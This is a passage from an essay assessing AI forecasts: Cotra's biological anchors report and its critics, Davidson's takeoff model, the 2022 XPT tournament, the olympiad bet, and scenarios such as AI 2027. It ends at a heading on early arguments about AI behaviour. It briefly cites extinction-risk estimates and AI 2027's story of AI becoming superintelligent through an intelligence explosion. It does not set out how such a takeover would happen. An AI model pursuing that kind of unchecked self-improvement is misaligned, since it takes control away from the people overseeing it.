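Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, described a related divide in *More Is Different for AI* (2022), although he was mainly concerned with what will go wrong rather than when. People who take what he called the Engineering approach start from problems in existing systems, such as Facebook's recommendations, and consider which will get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach start from very advanced systems and use thought experiments, such as Bostrom's paperclip-making machine. Both groups expect misaligned goals to be a growing problem, but the Philosophy group is more confident of this and thinks it could threaten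 humanity's existence. The two groups disagree more about self-driving cars that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Someone in the Philosophy group may expect more data to fix the cars, and worry instead about situations where people could not supply the right data even in principle.

Steinhardt at first sided more with the engineers, then came to agree partly with the philosophers. Larger AI systems had repeatedly behaved in ways that smaller ones did not, so he argued that anyone who took the engineering record seriously should expect more surprises, and that thought experiments were one of the few ways to prepare for them. He still thought philosophers undervalued experiments, because findings from today's systems generalize surprisingly far. He concluded that neither approach was satisfying and that nobody had a single good method.

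His comparison suggests that extrapolation should do well for quantities that have grown smoothly for years, such as the computing power used in training, but badly at predicting a new kind of behaviour, because there is no earlier trend to extend. Cotra could extrapolate the growth in computing power, but she also had to estimate how much a transformative AI would need, which was closer to a thought experiment.

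### The biological anchors report, step by step

Others had forecast AGI from the brain's computing power decades before Cotra. In 1988 Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on how many operations a second the human brain performs. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used similar reasoning and each predicted the late 2020s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Cotra's main change was to estimate the cost of training a system, and not just the computing power needed to run one. Training is the stage in which a system learns, through what Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* called "a massive amount of trial-and-error". It costs more for bigger models and harder tasks.

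In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) considered six hypotheses about how much computing transformative AI would take, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). Later summaries often count five. She gave most weight to three that start from the brain and differ only in how long the system has to wait for feedback while it learns.

Her central estimate for the brain was about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶, because human designs in 2020 seemed somewhat less sophisticated than the brain. From the proportions of existing neural networks, she estimated that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That is slightly fewer than the number of connections between cells in the brain. A model with more parameters needs more training data,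 so the full sum is

training FLOP = (FLOP per second) × (seconds per example) × (number of examples).

Cotra called the "seconds per example" the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the system needs before it's possible to tell whether a change in training has made it better or worse. This might be about the time it takes to produce a word if the task is writing grammatical English, or years if the task is running a company. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

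Moving from a short horizon to a long one raised her middle estimates for the brain-based hypotheses from about 10³¹ FLOP to about 10³⁸. The formula gives the lower figure for 10¹⁵ examples of one second each, because 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so year-long examples raise the total to about 3 × 10³⁸.

Cotra took both ends seriously. She thought systems with short horizons could already do much useful work, and in July 2020 she sketched how to automate a call centre. Developers would train a language model on internet text, adjust it with transcripts of real calls, and improve it further with people's ratings of its answers. Companies later built chatbots in much the same way. She also thought some human abilities might have come from natural selection over generations that each lasted years, and that a system might need equally slow feedback to learn them.

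The other three hypotheses have different starting points:

- The lifetime anchor is the computing that a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, this comes to roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is far fewer than in the brain-based versions.
- The evolution anchor is the computing done by the nervous systems of all the animals in the line of evolution that led to humans. Nematode worms are so numerous that Cotra could leave out every other animal.

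She then gave each hypothesis a probability, reduced the weight of the very low totals, and combined them.

**How much computing is available, and how fast is it growing?** In 2020 the largest well-known system was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra projected that companies would spend more on computing, each dollar would buy more of it, and better algorithms would achieve the same result with fewer operations.

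Forecasters multiply training computation by the gain from more efficient algorithms, and call the result effective compute. A new method that needs only a third as many operations to reach the same ability has the same effect as a computer three times as large. If companies train with 3.6 times as much computing as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently, effective compute rises nearly elevenfold.

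**When do the lines cross?** If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the waiting time is

years = log(needed ÷ available) ÷ log(yearly growth).

As a simplified example, suppose that AGI needs 10³⁵ FLOP, that the largest system so far has used 10²³, and that compute grows at a constant rate. The gap is twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. At 3.6x a year, closing it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. At 10.7x a year, it takes about 12 years.

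This formula does well on Valentine's tests. Anyone who knows three of its four quantities can work out the fourth, and if the date is wrong, at least one input must be wrong too. The estimate of what AGI needs does much worse, because nothing else in the model would have to change if the true figure were 10³¹ instead of 10³⁸.

Cotra's actual model used probabilities and more complicated growth rates. Her report gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052, and an almost 80 per cent chance by 2100, as the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Biological Anchors* (2022). She posted it on LessWrong as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warned that it might contain errors, and asked people not to spread it in simplified form. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thought the report had probably influenced many AI safety researchers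 in a major way, though few had read it in full.

### What went wrong

Alexander revisited the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computing, and so had more or less predicted the construction of giant data centres. Her big mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Epoch later estimated the increase at about 200 per cent, a tripling every year.

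Cotra had acknowledged this weakness. Of the four main parts of her model, algorithmic progress was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about", and most of her evidence came from one paper. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had taken six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, a famous system from 2012. The newest needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. The number of operations needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68 per cent a year.

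Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress than that. Researchers could work directly on a simple image test, she reasoned, but not on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative AI, because nobody had trained one. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Both arguments were sensible, but they moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings in compute, and much more remained to be gained at the frontier of AI.

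In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson published a revised model, in his *Takeoff speeds report*, that added a feedback loop in which AI systems do some AI research and so speed up further progress. Alexander explained in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) that the model implied about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do them all. By Alexander's account, the loop moved the middle date from 2053 to 2043. But the loop can't explain why the original forecast now looks late, since Alexander judged in early 2026 that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to have effects.

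Alexander reports that in 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, replacing the old guesses with Epoch's measurements. This was the most useful check on the model. Alexander compares the expected growth in effective compute, 3.6x a year, with the measured growth of 10.7x. The corrected model gives a date of about 2030.

Alexander gives 3.6x a year both as the growth the forecasters expected from chips and algorithms together and as Epoch's measurement of growth in raw computing power alone. If both figures are right, more and better chips delivered all the expected growth without any gain from algorithms. The forecasters must then have expected raw computing power to grow by only about 3.6 ÷ 1.3, or 2.8x a year. Other estimates differ more, with 2.5x expected in Davidson's interactive model and about 12x measured.

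The 2030 date came from two changes to Davidson's model, although Alexander presents it as the result of the first, correcting the growth rates. Faster growth alone moved the model's date from about 2040 to late 2034. The second change was a guess that AI systems in 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which lowered the computing required for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, or 5,000 times less. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and the average over a range of assumptions was 2030. The 2.5 per cent figure is hard to ground in evidence, a difficulty acknowledged in the recalculation.

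The toy example can show how much each correction matters. Every row uses the figures above and starts from a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. In the last two rows, the gap shrinks to 8.3 orders of magnitude because the requirement is 5,000 times lower.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Growth as the forecasters expected | 3.6x | 22 |
| Algorithms improve at the AlexNet rate, 68% a year | 4.7x | 18 |
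| Algorithms improve at 200% a year | 8.3x | 13 |
| All growth as Epoch measured it | 10.7x | 12 |
| Expected growth, lower requirement | 3.6x | 15 |
| Measured growth, lower requirement | 10.7x | 8 |

In this example, Cotra's decision to assume slower progress than in the AlexNet study added about four years to the forecast, and the study's own low figure added about five more. Correcting the growth of raw computing as well makes little further difference. Alexander was therefore right that one input caused most of the error in the growth rate. But the forecast also depends on the requirement, which nobody has measured.

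### Could any such report have worked?

A year after the report came out, Yudkowsky (2021) answered no in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he imagined conversations with earlier forecasters, beginning with Moravec and his prediction for 2010. He thought the amount of computing the brain uses revealed very little about how much an AI would need, because engineers would not build intelligence the way evolution had. He also thought that people might foresee that AGI would come eventually but could hardly ever get the date right. Researchers would keep looking for better methods, so if the current approach were not going to produce AGI until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a faster one first.

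He also cited "Platt's Law", a joke that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast fits it well, as do Kurzweil's and Legg's, but Moravec's two forecasts were for 22 and 41 years ahead. Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy at the time, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that comparing the report with these earlier attempts did little to undermine it. He had an interest in defending his own organisation's work, but the point is fair. Moravec asked when a computer would match the brain's speed, so his failure is weak evidence against a model that also counts the cost of training.

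The blogger nostalgebraist objected to the model on different grounds. According to Alexander, he argued that it amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's Law, the long fall in the price of computing, would continue. If computing gets cheaper for ever, someone will eventually be able to afford even an absurd method such as simulating the whole of animal evolution. He also said in passing that Cotra had based her forecast for algorithms on one paper about image classifiers, and that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

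Any slowing of Moore's Law has not been decisive so far, because companies have made up for it by spending more. But nostalgebraist was right that a long report can depend on one or two numbers, and the example he mentioned in passing turned out to be the important one.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI testing group Apollo Research, said that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values, rather than ranges, for inputs that nobody knew precisely. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had, with the benefit of two more years of data. The toy example supports his criticism, because if yearly growth could be anything from 2.5x to 12x, the wait could be anything from 30 years to 11. A range that wide would have given early dates a much higher probability. Cotra had provided tools for changing the inputs, but her published forecast gave less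 than a 10 per cent chance to a date as early as the one many people now consider most likely.

Alexander defended Cotra's model in 2026, arguing that a model deserves credit if it gives a good answer once its inputs are corrected. Cotra had assumed that more computing would keep producing better AI and that progress could be measured in effective FLOP. Both assumptions have largely held since 2020. Alexander accepted that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AGI before 2050. But Yudkowsky had also expected a change of method too large for the model's term for algorithmic progress to capture, much as no amount of money would have bought an aeroplane in 1900. Alexander did not think such a change had occurred.

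He was least convincing on how much computing AGI needs. He argued that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the high and low ones cancelled out and keeping only the most plausible one barely changed the result. But in the toy example, Cotra's range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ gives waits of 14 to 27 years at 3.6x a year, a larger spread than the mistake about growth caused. The anchors made little difference only because she averaged them, and it is still unknown whether that average is near the truth.

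He also ruled out the shortest horizon because, according to the research group METR, AI systems could already do tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished system can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is about how quickly a system gets feedback in training. A system could learn mostly from short examples and still do long tasks. If AI systems have largely learned this way, that supports the lower requirements, which would also help to explain why her date looks late.

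A reply on LessWrong argued that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method still held. Multiplying rough guesses works well if each is nearly right. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, will typically put the answer off by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7. But if one guess has no connection with reality, neither does the answer. The writer thought the nematode anchor had this problem, because the computing done by individual nematodes has no bearing on how humans came to be intelligent. The writer compared calling such an anchor harmless because another cancels it out to trusting an economist who forecasts 2.5 per cent growth by balancing a small chance of the Second Coming against a small chance of help from aliens.

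The reply also argued that the method had changed. Since 2024, developers have gained a great deal by letting models compute for longer before they answer. The writer estimated that GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The writer thought this was just the kind of shift Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander had mentioned the same development but thought it too small to count. Another commenter agreed with Alexander, arguing that longer computing soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so it gives a one-off gain and does not change the long-term trend.

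The two sides are judging different things. Yudkowsky has done better on the date so far, but he gave few numbers that anyone could check. The firmest one Alexander found was an even-odds bet with Caplan about 2030, which was not entirely serious. Because Cotra gave numbers, other people could find and correct a particular mistake. The reply's point about the anchors is still strong, because nobody can correct the estimate of what AGI needs in the same way until AGI exists. One commenter described a smaller problem of this kind from 2015, when reasonable assumptions about the future carbon fibre market gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. He told his bosses this and declined to give a number.

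### The date is still open

Nobody can score Cotra's forecast yet, because there is no general agreement that AGI has arrived. Arrival in 2030 would not refute the forecast, since she gave about a 10 per cent chance to a date that early, but it would count against her relative to forecasters who had thought it more likely. One who had given it a 50 per cent chance would have done five times better on that question. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median date to 2040.

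Karnofsky thought people were wrong to concentrate on the middle date, 2052. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the method was valuable because it showed roughly how long AGI could take. On that reading, the important result was the high probability of transformative AI this century, which would still be a useful warning if the middle date were wrong by twenty years. But readers who had plans to make naturally focused on 2052, and according to the LessWrong reply, the report had probably led effective altruists to choose worse policies.

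The evolution anchor is supposed to set an upper limit, since a search as large as evolution's should eventually find intelligence. Lin questioned even this limit in *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin*, giving reasons why the AI designs of 2022 might never scale up to AGI. Lin also objected that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that is small enough to search and contains one that could become AGI.

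The corrected forecasts assume that spending will keep rising, which is uncertain. At the recent pace, building the data centres for a new generation of AI would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, and running the systems for customers would cost about as much again. If growth in the toy example stayed at 10.7x until 2030 and then fell to 3x, with all of it coming from better algorithms, a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP would be met in about 2034 instead of about 2032. A requirement of 10³⁸, the top of Cotra's range for the brain-based anchors, would be met in about 2040 instead of about 2035. Progress in algorithms could also slow down, since researchers need computing power to test new ones, and that would make the dates later still.

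## How accurate were the dated forecasts?

Unlike Cotra, many forecasters named dates that have now passed. Their records are easy to misjudge because readers remember the correct forecasts, and forecasters who grade their own work decide what counts as correct.

A fair test needs forecasts with a date and a clear statement of what would count as right. Somebody other than the forecaster should grade the whole list, including the forgotten failures. Few records meet all these conditions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, comes fairly close. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The list is complete, but the report grades its own predictions, and its success rate is 48 per cent if partial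 hits earn nothing and 57 per cent if they earn half a point.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or other relevant fields. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate probability forecasts on short-range questions. Participants forecast in four stages, first alone and later in teams, and could earn money for being accurate and for persuading others. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

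The experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. The groups disagreed most about AI, where the median forecast for extinction was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and about 3 per cent among AI experts. Few participants changed their minds, even after four months of argument with money at stake.

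The 6 per cent figure is not a reliable guide to what experts in general think. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end. One reader suggested that experts who spend months of their spare time debating extinction risks are probably more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues. The answer format also matters. In a companion survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants.

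By mid-2025 the institute could check 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate overall as the superforecasters. But both groups badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four measures, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

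These findings are consistent because only some of the 38 questions were about AI. The experts were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In these cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Many other questions were about rare events that did not happen, so anyone who gave those a low probability scored well.

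For the same reason, two very crude methods did well. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

### The olympiad gold medal

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

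Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 that it did not. Scores range from 0, the best, to 1, the worst. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 per cent scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955, and the experts' forecast of 8.6 per cent scored (1 − 0.086)², or 0.835. Someone with no knowledge who guessed 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

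Yudkowsky also bet his reputation, but no money, on the medal against Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. Christiano staked his reputation too. In an exchange that began in late 2021, Christiano gave less than an 8 per cent chance to an AI winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score | Score if AI had failed |
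|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| A coin toss | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but he also thought the medal unlikely, and the result favours his forecast by only about two to one. One question can't settle who is the better forecaster, as the last column shows. If the AI systems had fallen a few marks short, the superforecasters would have had the best score in the table.

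The institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. This doesn't mean that the high and low estimates of extinction are equally good. The participants most and least worried about AI had given surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-range questions, so those answers could hardly show which side was right. The two groups disagreed about what happens after AI becomes very capable, which the tournament has not tested yet.

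### Three scenarios

Some forecasters wrote stories instead of answering set questions. A story can show how one event leads to another, but it is harder to score, because a reader has to decide which sentences were predictions.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast up to 2026, in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Alexander was not a neutral judge, since he had by then joined Kokotajlo in writing a sequel. Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter with no such connection, was also impressed, and credited Kokotajlo with foreseeing models that reason at length before they answer, heavy investment in apps that didn't quite work, a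 relative lull in 2024, and people dismissing frightening demonstrations because language models do all sorts of silly things.

Thane listed only what had struck him, and a full grading would also have to include Kokotajlo's extensive writing on AI-driven propaganda and censorship. Still, the scenario predicted many specific developments that few people expected in 2021. Kokotajlo recalls that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic told him at the time that it seemed about right. If so, his advantage came largely from paying attention to a small group of well-informed people and making fairly simple extrapolations.

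Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him as saying it was "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected the computing used in training to grow by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year, and algorithms to improve at the same rate. Together, these would increase effective compute tenfold each year, very close to the 10.7x a year that Epoch measured.

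Aschenbrenner's numbers for inputs have held up well. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026) found that in March 2026 spending on data centres and gains in algorithmic efficiency were ahead of his predictions, while the government's response and AI revenue were behind. Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and Harris's highest figure was $60 billion. Revenue has risen quickly since then, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic alone had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

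*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) sorted the main predictions into three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models, which anybody can download, would fade as the leading companies kept their methods secret. The scorecard puts the best Chinese open models only three to six months behind the leaders. A commenter disputed the grade, arguing that those models were still far behind and that investors believe the leading companies have an advantage worth paying for. The grade depends on how one reads the prediction. The best models are still proprietary, as Aschenbrenner said they would be. But he wanted laboratories locked down to keep the technology from rivals, and secrecy achieves much less if a rival can download something similar a few months later.

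Neither grading is ideal. Harris had the AI system Claude do the substantive analysis. The scorecard's author also relied heavily on Claude, and runs a website that tracks the predictions. But both were willing to mark Aschenbrenner down. His central forecast, about AI researchers in 2027, remains open.

The most widely read scenario was *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's new organisation, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027, speeds up research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Many readers missed that Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 a plausible year for this, not their median forecast.

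*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), one of two assessments the forecasters have made of their own work, compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario and found progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The forecasters had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue, about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. The leading company was predicted to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its actual lead was two months at most. The forecasters judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, but admitted that some had already been true when they published the scenario.

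If progress stays at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario placed at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen about 32 months after publication (21 ÷ 0.65), in late 2027. Events from the end of 2027 would move to the middle of 2029. The forecasters expected slower growth in computing and staff to add several more months.

In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of this rise may come from dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the inaccurate one about software repairs. The project disclosed the change, and leaving out old data is reasonable when estimating the current pace, but an assessment of *AI 2027*'s accuracy should include the dropped predictions. The update also recorded clear misses. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI companies into a national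 project by mid-2026, but this had not happened. Its largest numerical error was to predict far more public concern about AI than a survey found.

Critics have been harder on the calculations behind the 2027 date than on the story. One of the two methods started from the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability. The authors put this at 15 minutes, expected it to double in four and a half months, and gave about a 40 per cent chance to a version in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. A computational physicist who went through the code pointed out what this implies. The time needed for endless doublings is

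4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

Under that assumption, AI systems can complete tasks of infinite length within four years, regardless of what they can do today. Someone else tested this by changing the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second. With that change, the full model's most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still 2026, although its median moved to 2035. The original model treated the 10 per cent figure as certain, with little evidence given for it.

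The physicist also fitted two different curves to the historical measurements. Both matched the data almost perfectly, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other reached tasks of a few months. Eleven data points were too few to choose between them. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted several criticisms and revised the model. He also agreed that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model. That mistake affects the grading, because the real length of tasks is growing at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the model that reaches 2027, but at 66 per cent of the pace on the faulty graph.

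The scenario's fairly good results so far don't vindicate those calculations, since a rough story can be right for reasons its authors didn't model. The results are also weak evidence about the intelligence explosion, the part that made the scenario famous, because only forecasts for the period before it have come due. Kokotajlo told Thane that "What 2026 Looks Like" had only tried to predict ordinary growth in AI capabilities and its effects, whereas *AI 2027* does that for about two years before the intelligence explosion starts.

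### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict AI progress that year. They all faced the same questions, and nobody could drop the bad answers afterwards. Most were early in their careers and followed AI closely. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Cotra came third in the results, which Epoch AI published.

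| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
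| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts of AI progress are much better than the ones from 2022. The comparison is a little unfair to the XPT's participants, who had to look up to three years ahead and many of whom had no special interest in AI. Faulty test cases may also explain some of the forecasters' error on software repairs, by holding down the scores. OpenAI audited 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems in February 2026 and found that the tests for at least 59 per cent of those audited, or about 16 per cent of the whole set, rejected correct solutions.

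Actual revenue was almost twice the respondents' median forecast, even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anybody. The starting figure they had been given was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and the threefold growth that the bolder respondents expected would have brought it to $19.2 billion. But the respondents expected the public to become worried about AI much faster than it did.

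Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. As in the tournament, people with very different long-run views forecast the near future about equally well. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, for instance, can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because Erdil thinks the scores are a poor measure of how close AGI is.

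Well-known people who made public predictions did worse than these panels, mostly by expecting too much. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve predictions about 2025. One was right, one was partly right and ten were wrong to some degree. Nine of the ten overestimated AI, and the tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated it. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four of the hard tasks on a list he had drawn up with Miles Brundage.

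Taylor chose the predictions herself, and warns that people who make striking claims about next year tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive. Her sample therefore doesn't show how accurate AI forecasters are in general, though it is fairly representative of the forecasts that spread on social media. Some of these forecasts were too early but not completely wrong. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false. Fourteen months later, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code the company merged, which is close to his figure, but late and at only one company.

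### Where timelines stand now

Forecasters have moved their expected dates both later and earlier. On Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts from the public, the average forecaster at the end of 2024 gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2031. By February 2026, according to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, those dates were 2029 and 2033, so the expected wait was no shorter than it had been fourteen months earlier. The AI Futures Project says its timelines also lengthened during 2025, but they then shortened again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

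Their latest method is simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The estimate of current speed is the least reliable of the three. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that they were working four times as fast, but a METR study measured a gain of no more than 20 per cent, which METR itself thought was too low. Starting from 20 per cent, it would take log₂(19 ÷ 0.2) × 5, or about 33 months, only a year longer.

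The AI Futures Project gets similar dates when it extrapolates revenue or the length of tasks instead, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. They say they tried not to look at the results before choosing, except that Lifland saw the simple model's results before he set his own numbers. They also specify that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. This is sensible to forecast, but it will make the forecasts harder to score, because any slowdown by governments or companies would excuse a missed date.

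Other forecasters give dates that span more than twenty years, partly because they are forecasting different things. Musk's date is among the earliest. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, is much more cautious. The latest dates come from a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Middle or stated date |
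|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI smarter than any human at anything | end of 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | A company would sooner lose all its programmers than its coding AI | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a long conversation and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Karpathy | AGI | about 2035 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
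| Experts on the institute's panel | The same | 2050 |

The institute's dates are even later than they look, because they apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median panellist gave that an 80 per cent chance. On the experts' figures, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of that, or 40 per cent. The definition explains some of the difference from Kokotajlo's date, since an AI could replace every programmer years before it outperformed nearly all lawyers, architects and doctors at their desk work, but it probably doesn't explain twenty years of it. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, the same error experts made in 2022.

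The next batch of XPT questions falls due in 2030. One of them is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

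## How accurate were the early arguments about how AI would behave?

The early writers mostly described how advanced AI would behave whenever it arrived, and people can now compare those descriptions with real systems. AI companies run language models as agents that work through many steps with little supervision, and keep transcripts of what each agent writes and does. But Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote mostly about systems far more capable than today's. Finding a tendency they described in a weaker system supports their claim about that tendency, but it doesn't establish that a stronger system would cause a catastrophe.

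### The Hugging Face incident

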